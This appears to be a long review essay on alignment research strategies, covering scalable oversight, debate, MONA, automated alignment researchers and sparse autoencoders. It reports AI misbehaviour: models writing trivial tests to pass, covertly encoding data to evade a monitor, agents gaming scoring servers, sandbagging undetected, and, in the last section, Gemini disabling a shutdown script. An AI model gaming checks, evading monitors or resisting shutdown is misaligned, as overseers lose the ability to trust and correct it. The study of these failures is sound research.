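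They also gave two reasons why even these figures might be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's mistakes. And GPT-4's training text already contained human-level answers to many of these tasks, whereas no such text exists for superhuman tasks. The confidence method lets the student overrule its supervisor, which helps only if the student's own view is the one its developers would want.

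Other researchers have taken up the experiment. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, for example, a 2025 paper, uses the same three steps and the same measure.

### Critic models

OpenAI also tried to improve the supervisor. McAleese and colleagues, who were on the Superalignment team too, trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that writes comments on the errors in an answer. Training it required answers with known errors, so contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic model missed the bug at least once in three tries. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

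Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where ChatGPT had made the errors itself. The models also caught more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each task. However, the models reported far more nitpicks and nonexistent bugs. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many problems as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims.

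OpenAI then ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a reviewer had rated "flawless". When contractors used a critique to recheck answers the critic had objected to, they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Contractors who rechecked "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of them. Some of this difference may be due to persuasion, since a reviewer who reads a confident criticism may lower the rating even if the criticism is wrong.

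McAleese and colleagues did not test whether better feedback produces a better model. They said the ideal experiment, training models with and without the critic's help and comparing the results, was too expensive. Critics might also introduce consistent biases into the training data. Critique was only the first step of recursive reward modeling, the main method in OpenAI's 2022 plan, and the researchers did not know whether the later steps would work.

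### Debate with weaker judges

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that telling the truth would be the best way for an AI system to win over a weaker judge.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate at Google DeepMind on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of varying ability judged them. On some tasks, only the debaters could read the article that contained the answer. On the others, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was usually less capable. The researchers compared debate with having the judge answer alone and with consultancy, in which a single AI argued for an answer that was wrong half the time and the judge could question the AI.

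Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. A judge working alone was a harder comparison. When the judge couldn't see the article, a debate usually helped, though less than reading the article would have. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, a debate helped little or not at all. GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better with a debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant gain, and the smallest judge did worse. Extra rounds of argument made no significant difference.

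The result was more encouraging when the AI chose which answer to defend. A lone consultant convinced the judge equally well whether it was right or wrong. In a debate, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong answer, though a bit worse at accepting a right one. This version is closer to ordinary use, because a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. Kenton and colleagues also compare consultancy to the setup of Anthropic's 2022 experiment on scalable oversight, in which a language model improved people's performance at a task.

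Kenton and colleagues called their debate results "weakly promising". A month later, Shah and colleagues were blunter in the team's self-review. They reported that debate did significantly worse than giving the judge the full information, that it didn't help weak judges who already had the information, and that stronger debaters had not clearly led to much more accurate judgments. They said debate could not succeed in the long run without this last effect. They blamed the judges, since the debaters' arguments seemed quite good, and planned to train better judges before training the debaters.

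This explanation is plausible, because models get more practice at answering questions than at judging arguments. It is also convenient, because it gives researchers a reason not to abandon the approach until someone has trained the judges.

### When a false argument hides its flaw

Debate also had a theoretical problem. In the original version, one debater breaks a hard claim into smaller ones, the opponent picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until a person can check the remaining claim. A dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking an easy question into hard pieces. Both debaters may know that one piece is false without knowing which. These "obfuscated arguments" arose naturally in experiments in 2020.

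The standard example is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that this number isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is, divide the possible factors into ranges, and say that no range contains one. To win, the opponent has to name a range that does contain a factor, which means factoring the number. Nobody knows a fast way to do that, and some encryption relies on this.

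Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the opponent's job. The opponent, now called the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only has to say how likely each claim is. The debate goes like this:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns more at this stage if its answer agrees with the estimate.
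2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these don't fit its earlier estimate, and the prover correctly said which way the estimate was off, the prover earns a reward and the estimator loses the same amount.
4. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for that subclaim.
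5. A person judges the final, simple claim, and the estimator's last probability is scored against this verdict.

Suppose the prover divides the possible factors into four ranges, and neither AI can tell which one contains the factor. The estimator gives each range a one-in-four chance. The prover can gain only by picking a range where that estimate is badly wrong, but it doesn't know which one to pick. It will probably pick a range with no factor, where the estimate was off by only a quarter. If it divides that range into four again, the next estimate will probably be off by no more than a sixteenth. The prover therefore has little to gain from obfuscation.

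An estimator can defeat an honest prover whose argument is delicate by giving many subclaims slightly low probabilities. The proof therefore requires the argument to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. The protocol rejects arguments that are not stable enough, even true ones, which makes it less useful but keeps it safe.

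This is a mathematical result, and it assumes that the prover can answer its own subclaims. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem. The last three authors, who work at two American universities, found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated 23 July 2026. Shah and Farquhar, writing the same month, describe the protocol as progress but don't mention the error.

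### What to show a human rater

Google DeepMind also studied how to help human raters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid ratings that matched the most common one. The researchers let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and gave the other 280 to people.

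| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 | Accuracy on the 280 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 and seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% | not given here |

The researchers tried ten kinds of assistance. People did best when they saw only search results and quotations. When they also saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much, which Shah and Farquhar say could reduce overall accuracy. The 280 sentences were the hardest for the AI, so trusting it on them was a poor strategy.

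Shah and Farquhar also write that AI-generated evidence "helps a lot". According to the paper, however, the evidence stopped helping once raters had gained practice, and showing them the AI's conclusions became harmful. A company that used such an assistant for months might therefore benefit much less than the table suggests.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also found that the benefit of AI assistance depends on whether the AI is right. On 122 difficult items, one form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was correct. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

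### Rewarding only plans that people understand

Google DeepMind's myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) limits what a model can learn to do, whereas the methods so far try to improve the judge. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to maximize its total reward over time, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where a γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. A model can therefore learn to use an early step to rig a later one. In MONA, the model is rewarded for each action only with the immediate reward plus an approval score, r₁ + a₁, where a₁ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base this score on what the action led to, because that could bring back the incentive for multi-step hacks.

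In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried this on a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash that wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote much better programs. In a second experiment, the ordinarily trained model secretly encoded loan applicants' nationality to get past a monitor, but the MONA model did not.

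MONA is close to the process-oriented learning that Anthropic bet on in 2023, so these results also offer some small-scale support for that bet. MONA can't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as flattering the user. It would also stop a model from learning brilliant plans that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. As an example of such a plan, Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, that top players first took for a blunder. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

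### Scoring the bet

With AI help, people have met the first half of the test in OpenAI's 2022 plan, judging work too hard for them to judge alone, but only in narrow settings such as short pieces of code and single factual sentences. There is much less evidence that they can also spot deceptive solutions. Kenton's judges caught more wrong answers in debates, but the debaters came from models trained to be honest, so they may have been bad at deceiving the judges.

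None of these experiments comes close to Anthropic's higher standard of safely training systems beyond human ability. The critic, debate and rater studies all measured the quality of judgments but did not use those judgments to train a model. The approach has therefore partly succeeded in its early steps, but its main claim remains unproven. Even complete success might not be enough, since Shah and colleagues warned in 2024 that a model trained with perfect oversight could still behave badly in new situations.

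Google DeepMind may know more about debate than it has published, since Shah and Farquhar say that most of its oversight team's effort goes into the unpublished debate experiments. This shows that the company hasn't abandoned debate. It is also mild evidence that the team still finds debate promising, because the company's researchers cut back on sparse autoencoders when those disappointed, but it doesn't show that debate works. Outsiders can't tell whether the team carried out its 2024 plan to train judges and then debaters, or whether that training closed the gaps. Publication may be slow, or the company may have other reasons to wait. The public evidence has moved more slowly than the private work. When *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* compared debate with consultancy in September 2026, the experiments it cited dated from 2023 and 2024.

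OpenAI no longer has the team behind the weak-to-strong and critic studies, and it now emphasizes chain-of-thought monitoring. It uses AI evaluators in training, which reduces the need for human raters but leaves open how people can check the evaluators. Pachocki's admission about generalization means the question behind the weak-to-strong work is still open too.

Anthropic has continued to work on that question. In June 2025 it published a method for drawing out a pretrained model's skills without supervision, and in March 2026 it tested such methods on datasets meant to be more realistic. The March tests also covered methods that train a model on easy problems in the hope that it will handle hard ones. In April 2026 it reported that its AI agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

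## Using AI to do alignment research

Anthropic's April 2026 result is part of an older bet that AI systems can take over most alignment research. Automated research was the last part of OpenAI's 2022 plan and became the Superalignment team's main goal a year later. The bet depends on the plan's premise that alignment research is much easier to check than to produce. If that is wrong, AI systems will produce research faster than anyone can check it.

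### Leike's case

Leike made the fullest argument for the bet in December 2022, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He had once thought people needed to find a complete solution to alignment, but now thought they only needed an AI system that could make more progress on it than they could. He argued that the system wouldn't have to be fully aligned, because people would distrust its work and discard whatever they couldn't evaluate. He also expected that it wouldn't need internet access, persistent memory or long-term goals.

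Leike argued that judging something is easier than producing it in most areas of life. For example, football fans can see who is winning even if they can't play well. His best evidence came from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Separate review committees still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

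This figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committices that each accept a quarter of papers at random will still agree 62.5% of the time. Reviewers can also agree on a wrong judgment.

Leike admitted that none of this proved that alignment research is easier to check than to produce. Checking is sometimes harder, as it is with signatures, since signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. A malicious AI could plant a hidden flaw in a model just by controlling the randomness in its training, and a reviewer unaware of this trick would miss it. Reviewers can't test code they suspect is dangerous by running it, and rewriting it might be easier than checking it.

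His fallback argument was that human research needs the premise too. If nobody can judge alignment research, a person who solves the problem won't be able to convince anyone else. In 2023 he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the approach was "pretty likely" to work.

### The main objections

In March 2022, Leike wrote an essay called *A minimal viable product for alignment*. A commenter on the forum copy objected that an AI system trained to produce research that looks promising to reviewers is also rewarded for research that fools them. Leike accepted that any measure of research quality would eventually fail in this way, but he thought some measures would be useful for a while.

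The other big objection, which Leike had admitted in March 2022, is that the same systems could speed up capabilities, because most alignment work is ordinary machine-learning research, such as writing code and training models. He replied that December that companies would automate such research anyway, and suggested using the systems on questions that matter mostly for alignment. He also argued that automation would let a company turn computing power into alignment research, so it could assign more chips whenever its techniques fell short.

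The later essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* treats the capabilities problem as a reason to pursue automation, because safety will fall behind if AI greatly speeds up capabilities work while safety work still depends on a small number of people. It concludes that people should try extremely hard to automate alignment research, despite the many ways it could fail.

### What happened to Superalignment

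In July 2023 Leike and Sutskever announced a four-year plan to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To align this system, they planned to develop a training method for tasks people can't evaluate, search automatically for bad behavior and suspicious patterns inside the model, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their techniques caught them.

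The forum post *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce* praised the resources OpenAI committed, but its writer couldn't see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier.

The team's weak-to-strong and CriticGPT studies both addressed the training method, and neither produced an automated researcher. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike resigned days later. The company then told the remaining staff of about 25 that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

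Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to the promised share. He cited six people familiar with its work, who said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down requests for more chips. All six were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, but their account fits what Leike said publicly. They disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried to remove Altman, while one said it had been there from the beginning.

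The pledge was also vague. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. The announcement also promised the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", which other teams might work on too. OpenAI could therefore argue that it still has until July 2027 to keep the pledge, but it would have to show how it was counting the computing power.

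Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said that the company would focus much more on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. The episode counts against Leike's point about assigning more chips, because the chips existed but, by these accounts, the people who controlled them wanted them for something else.

### OpenAI's research intern

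In 2025, OpenAI returned to the goal of automating research, this time for AI research in general. The Information reported that Pachocki predicted the company would have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more advanced AI researcher by March 2028.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. It defines an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The March 2028 system would also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

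Some of OpenAI's evidence shows only that it uses agents heavily. By mid-August, its research organization was running 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. This ratio measures effort, and agents can spend a long time on work that nobody uses.

OpenAI's figures on success are more useful. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. This makes the claim weaker than it sounds, because these tasks are much shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition. It doesn't refute the claim, since human interns need help too. Agents also did very little high-level planning.

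OpenAI gave no separate figures for alignment research. It wrote that an automated AI researcher "can also be" an automated alignment researcher, the overlap that worried Leike's critics. It also wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, and that it couldn't assume safety would keep pace. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) had already concluded in March that models were becoming better aligned, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

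The announcement also gives some evidence of how spare chips are used. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and their share of the reinforcement-learning computing it analyzed fell by 59.2% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the computing this freed.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic has tested the bet more directly. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), by Wen, Qiu and colleagues including Leike, gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the problem that Leike's old team had posed in 2023, which was to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings and code. They could submit results to a scoring server as often as they liked.

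The main task was to predict which chat answers people prefer. This resembles reward modeling, where Burns and colleagues had usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap. Two of the Anthropic researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. The agents recovered 97% in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

The comparison favors the agents somewhat, because the humans were tuning other people's methods while the agents could invent their own. Unlimited submissions also let the agents keep whatever happened to score well on the test. The best method also worked on math and coding problems, but another promising one failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected they had adapted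 it badly.

The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On the math problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could ignore the weak model. They also worked out some hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up.

#### The August study

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, turned to ten known problems, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one chip, and three to five public benchmarks measured the result:

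share of gap closed = (score − baseline) ÷ (perfect score − baseline)

The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scores zero, though its ordinary average would be 40%. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

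The top method for each of the ten problems beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the humans had one attempt and no chance to improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 and so was partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues did not treat this as a direct comparison, and noted that researchers at the leading companies, with more time and resources, might have had better ideas.

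They then gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark had written in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that choosing research directions was the only meaningful human role in the April study. In that study, agents made much faster progress when each started with a different direction. The August agents still relied on human ideas because they all began with a survey of published research.

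Anthropic's researchers also tried something closer to the original plan, in which one model helps align a more capable successor. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 brought the model to 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that audit, which covered just the ten chosen problems. The researchers didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

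### Can people judge the work?

Both studies tested whether agents can improve a score, which leaves the premise about judging research largely untested. Anthropic's researchers chose these problems because a benchmark could show whether a method had worked. In OpenAI's plan, people would have to judge that themselves, with AI help.

The April study offers some informal support for the premise. Wen and colleagues wrote that they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with them. But they expected this to change, and thought agents rewarded only for results would eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

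Judging research also includes checking for cheating. In August, Chen and colleagues used AI monitors, which caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues added that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Anthropic had reported in March 2025 that models could deliberately underperform at machine-learning research without simple AI monitors detecting it.

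In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that using AI to do alignment research could go badly wrong even if the AI systems never sabotage anything. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is good. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous, they argue, when human judgment is systematically wrong, because training on human approval then teaches the AI to make mistakes that people don't notice.

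The main example is deciding whether the next model is safe. Researchers can't release a powerful model to see if it causes a disaster, so they have to combine the results of indirect tests. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, it could be as high as 10%. Copies of one AI system are more likely to share such mistakes, and they would produce far more research to check.

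This is a good answer to Leike's fallback argument. Human researchers make undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect the AI's errors to be harder to spot. They don't estimate how often reviewers would miss them, and most of the failures they cite in current models are fairly easy to catch. On impossible coding tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that such behavior comes mainly from poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training.

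Bowkis and colleagues think the two most promising remedies are better generalization and scalable oversight, which the Superalignment team also researched. Automating alignment research may therefore require solving much of the alignment problem first. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck is shifting from proposing ideas to designing evaluations. Someone still has to decide whether a good score means a safe model, and neither study showed that people or AI can do this reliably.

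### Scoring the bet before July 2027

An automated alignment researcher now exists for problems with a clear score, which is progress since 2022, but it is less restricted than the system Leike had in mind. The August agents searched the web, kept memory files, and wrote and ran their own code for up to 48 hours. Some of his restrictions may still be practical, because when Chen and colleagues removed internet access in one test, they detected no loss in performance.

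Superalignment's goal of solving the core technical challenges was much more ambitious, and Leike and Sutskever said that success would include convincing other researchers. That hasn't happened, and Leike, quoted in Transformer, says that a problem can be solvable without having been solved yet. Meeting the July 2027 deadline is possible but looks unlikely. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is now March 2028, eight months after that deadline.

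## Interpretability and the negative results on sparse autoencoders

In 2023, Anthropic hoped that interpretability could tell safe models from deceptive ones, which would require a practical tool. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both invested heavily in one such tool, the sparse autoencoder. Google DeepMind's researchers later published a detailed account of why they had moved away from it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

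When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A single number rarely corresponds to one concept. Models seem to represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list by giving each concept its own combination of numbers, called a direction. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find these directions.

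It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts both halves to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets the penalty for each active feature. Some versions penalize the total strength of the features instead of counting them. Without a penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct the activation from a mix of features that people can't interpret.

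Suppose an activation has two numbers, (3, 4.5), and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reproduce the activation exactly with the first two features, at strengths 3 and 4.5. It can also use the third feature alone, at strength 5.4, which gives (3.24, 4.32) and a squared error of 0.09.

| Features used | Reconstruction error | Loss when λ = 0.5 | Loss when λ = 0.05 |
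|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Third only | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.14 |

With the higher penalty, the autoencoder uses the single feature, which is what researchers want if the third direction matches a real concept. But the autoencoder also discards a small part of the activation, and the formula does not distinguish harmless noise from information that someone will need later.

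Real autoencoders are much larger. Google DeepMind trained some with about 131,000 features for a single layer of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. Researchers try to work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

### Why the companies invested

According to agarriga's *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, two teams came up with the method in 2023, one at Anthropic and one at the startup Conjecture. Anthropic later released Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which it had amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

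Google DeepMind's interpretability team hoped for a way to translate any activation into terms people could understand, which would make much of interpretability easier. Some researchers hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's features, which they could search for anything dangerous. In its first progress update, in April 2024, Google DeepMind said the team's two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and do more basic science on them.

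The team designed two new types of sparse autoencoder, Gated and JumpReLU, which reconstructed activations more accurately at a given level of sparsity. Shah and colleagues reported that raters who didn't know which design the features came from found them no less interpretable. But nobody had a list of a model's true features to compare them with, so better reconstruction did not show that the autoencoders were finding the right ones.

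### The March 2025 test

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, published a more practical test. They reasoned that autoencoders should already be useful for easier tasks if they would eventually help with something as difficult as catching a deceptive model. They wanted a task that people cared about for its own sake and could describe without mentioning interpretability, so they chose detecting harmful user requests, including those that used jailbreaks.

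The main competitor was a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each number in an activation a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The classifier learns the weights w and the constant b from labeled examples, and a high score means the request is probably harmful. Smith and colleagues also trained classifiers that could use only one to 50 of the autoencoder's features.

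They expected linear probes to do better on data similar to the training set, because a probe learns the task directly from all of the model's activations. They thought the autoencoder might do better on unfamiliar data, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns, such as a style of punctuation that was common in the harmful examples.

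#### Data and results

The training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, with 4,046 examples for training and another 1,014 for validation. The test on unfamiliar data had 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks that the classifiers had not seen in training. The researchers also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as some that only asked the model to repeat a harmful request in capital letters.

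They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

| Classifier | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of about 0.999 |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training set | Worse than the linear probe, though the best feature came close in some cases |
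| Several autoencoder features | Nearly perfect with about 20 features | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | Almost as good as on the activations | 0.048 lower than on the activations |

The last row suggests that the autoencoder discarded information the task needed. The loss was only 0.0018 on familiar test data, so the researchers would have missed most of it by testing only on that data.

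Smith and colleagues suspected at first that their training data had put the method at a disadvantage, because their original autoencoders had learned from general text instead of conversations. Training them further on chat data closed about half of the gap. Several other variations made no clear difference.

The autoencoders did help the researchers find flaws in their data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for spotting harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. The harmless prompts, from Alpaca, included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The researchers removed such differences, which also stopped the linear probes from learning them, so the final comparison understates what the autoencoders contributed.

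#### Four explanations

The researchers gave four possible reasons for the failure on unfamiliar data:

- Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, so even a perfect autoencoder would not have helped.
- The autoencoder may have learned the right concepts in a distorted form.
- It may have missed some of the concepts entirely.
- It may represent accidental patterns just as well as real concepts, which would give a classifier no reason to prefer the real ones.

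They guessed that several of these were true. Better training might fix distorted or missing concepts, but it wouldn't help if harmful intent can't be broken down in this way. They had also become less sure that their original prediction made sense, even for an ideal autoencoder.

#### The decision to deprioritize

Smith and colleagues wrote that this result alone would not have changed their plans. They also cited disappointing results from other researchers who had used autoencoders to steer models, remove knowledge from them and detect deceptive behavior. The features also had known flaws. In "feature absorption", for instance, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a more general one should cover, leaving unexpected gaps in the general feature.

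The team lowered the priority of research on the autoencoders themselves and moved to other projects, such as studying deliberately deceptive models. It suggested that the field had overinvested in the method but did not call the method useless. The team said it might return to that research if someone made significant progress on the main flaws.

Some of the supporting evidence comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which compared probes on a wide variety of datasets and found that those using autoencoders rarely performed best. It also found that simpler methods could uncover the same accidental patterns in data. Two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, also worked on the March post. This overlap makes the agreement between the two less surprising, though it doesn't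 make the experiments less sound.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a later paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, supports the team's doubts about reconstruction scores. It tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data.

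### Was it the right test?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought Smith and colleagues had tested the wrong claim. He argued that even if an autoencoder separated a model's activations perfectly into concepts, a classifier that used only a few of them might not generalize any better. The experiment tested whether relying on a few concepts helps with classification. He also said that a linear probe is ordinary machine learning if nobody studies the direction it finds. He concluded that if probes do better than autoencoders, people should be less optimistic about interpretability as a whole, not just about autoencoders.

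One of the researchers behind the post replied that people care about harmful intent, so a practical tool should be able to detect it. A slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggested that the autoencoders had not learned the right concept.

Another commenter thought the test favored the probes. The researchers began with a human concept and clean labels, which is ideal for a linear probe. An autoencoder is meant to find the model's own concepts, which might differ slightly from those in a benchmark. The commenter suggested that predicting what the model would do, such as whether it would refuse a request, would have been a fairer test of whether the features reflect how the model works.

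Marks saw the most promise in problems where labeled data can't isolate the behavior. For example, a model might give the answer it computes to be correct, or the answer it expects its user to believe. If the two answers match in every training example, a probe can't learn the difference, but interpretability might still separate the two mechanisms. Marks and his colleagues had tried a small version of this on a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies. They removed features related to gender without needing data that isolated gender.

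Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, which made Marks less confident that his method would succeed on harder problems. He still thought the argument for it was sound. In the same discussion, someone doubted that developers would often lack the needed data if they put as much effort into collecting it as into interpretability. The disagreement is hard to settle with current models because researchers can usually construct the missing data when they know what they are looking for.

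### Proxy tasks and simple methods

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a general argument for its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks and would work directly on problems that matter for AGI safety. It admitted "significant tactical errors" in its work on autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction and sparsity scores when it could have learned more, and faster, from practical tests.

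The team now starts from a long-term goal, which it calls a North Star, and picks a proxy task that researchers can measure on today's models. If the goal is to find hidden aims in future systems, the proxy task might be to uncover a secret aim that other researchers have given a current model. Researchers try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only when those fail. For open-ended exploration, the team tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working.

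A proxy task can also mislead. The team gave the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it openly writes that it is about to lie. This detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such confessions but fail against strategic deception. The team therefore recommended that researchers keep trying to break their own tests. The forum post *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the new approach but objects that it doesn't explain how researchers would notice when a proxy task stops tracking the real goal. This is a serious gap because the reconstruction score had also looked like a reasonable measure of progress.

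#### Investigating a model that resisted shutdown

The team's work on shutdown resistance shows how far it had moved from autoencoders. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems on a computer when it received a warning that the computer would shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being told to let the shutdown happen.

Gemini's failure to allow the shutdown could have been a sign of self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

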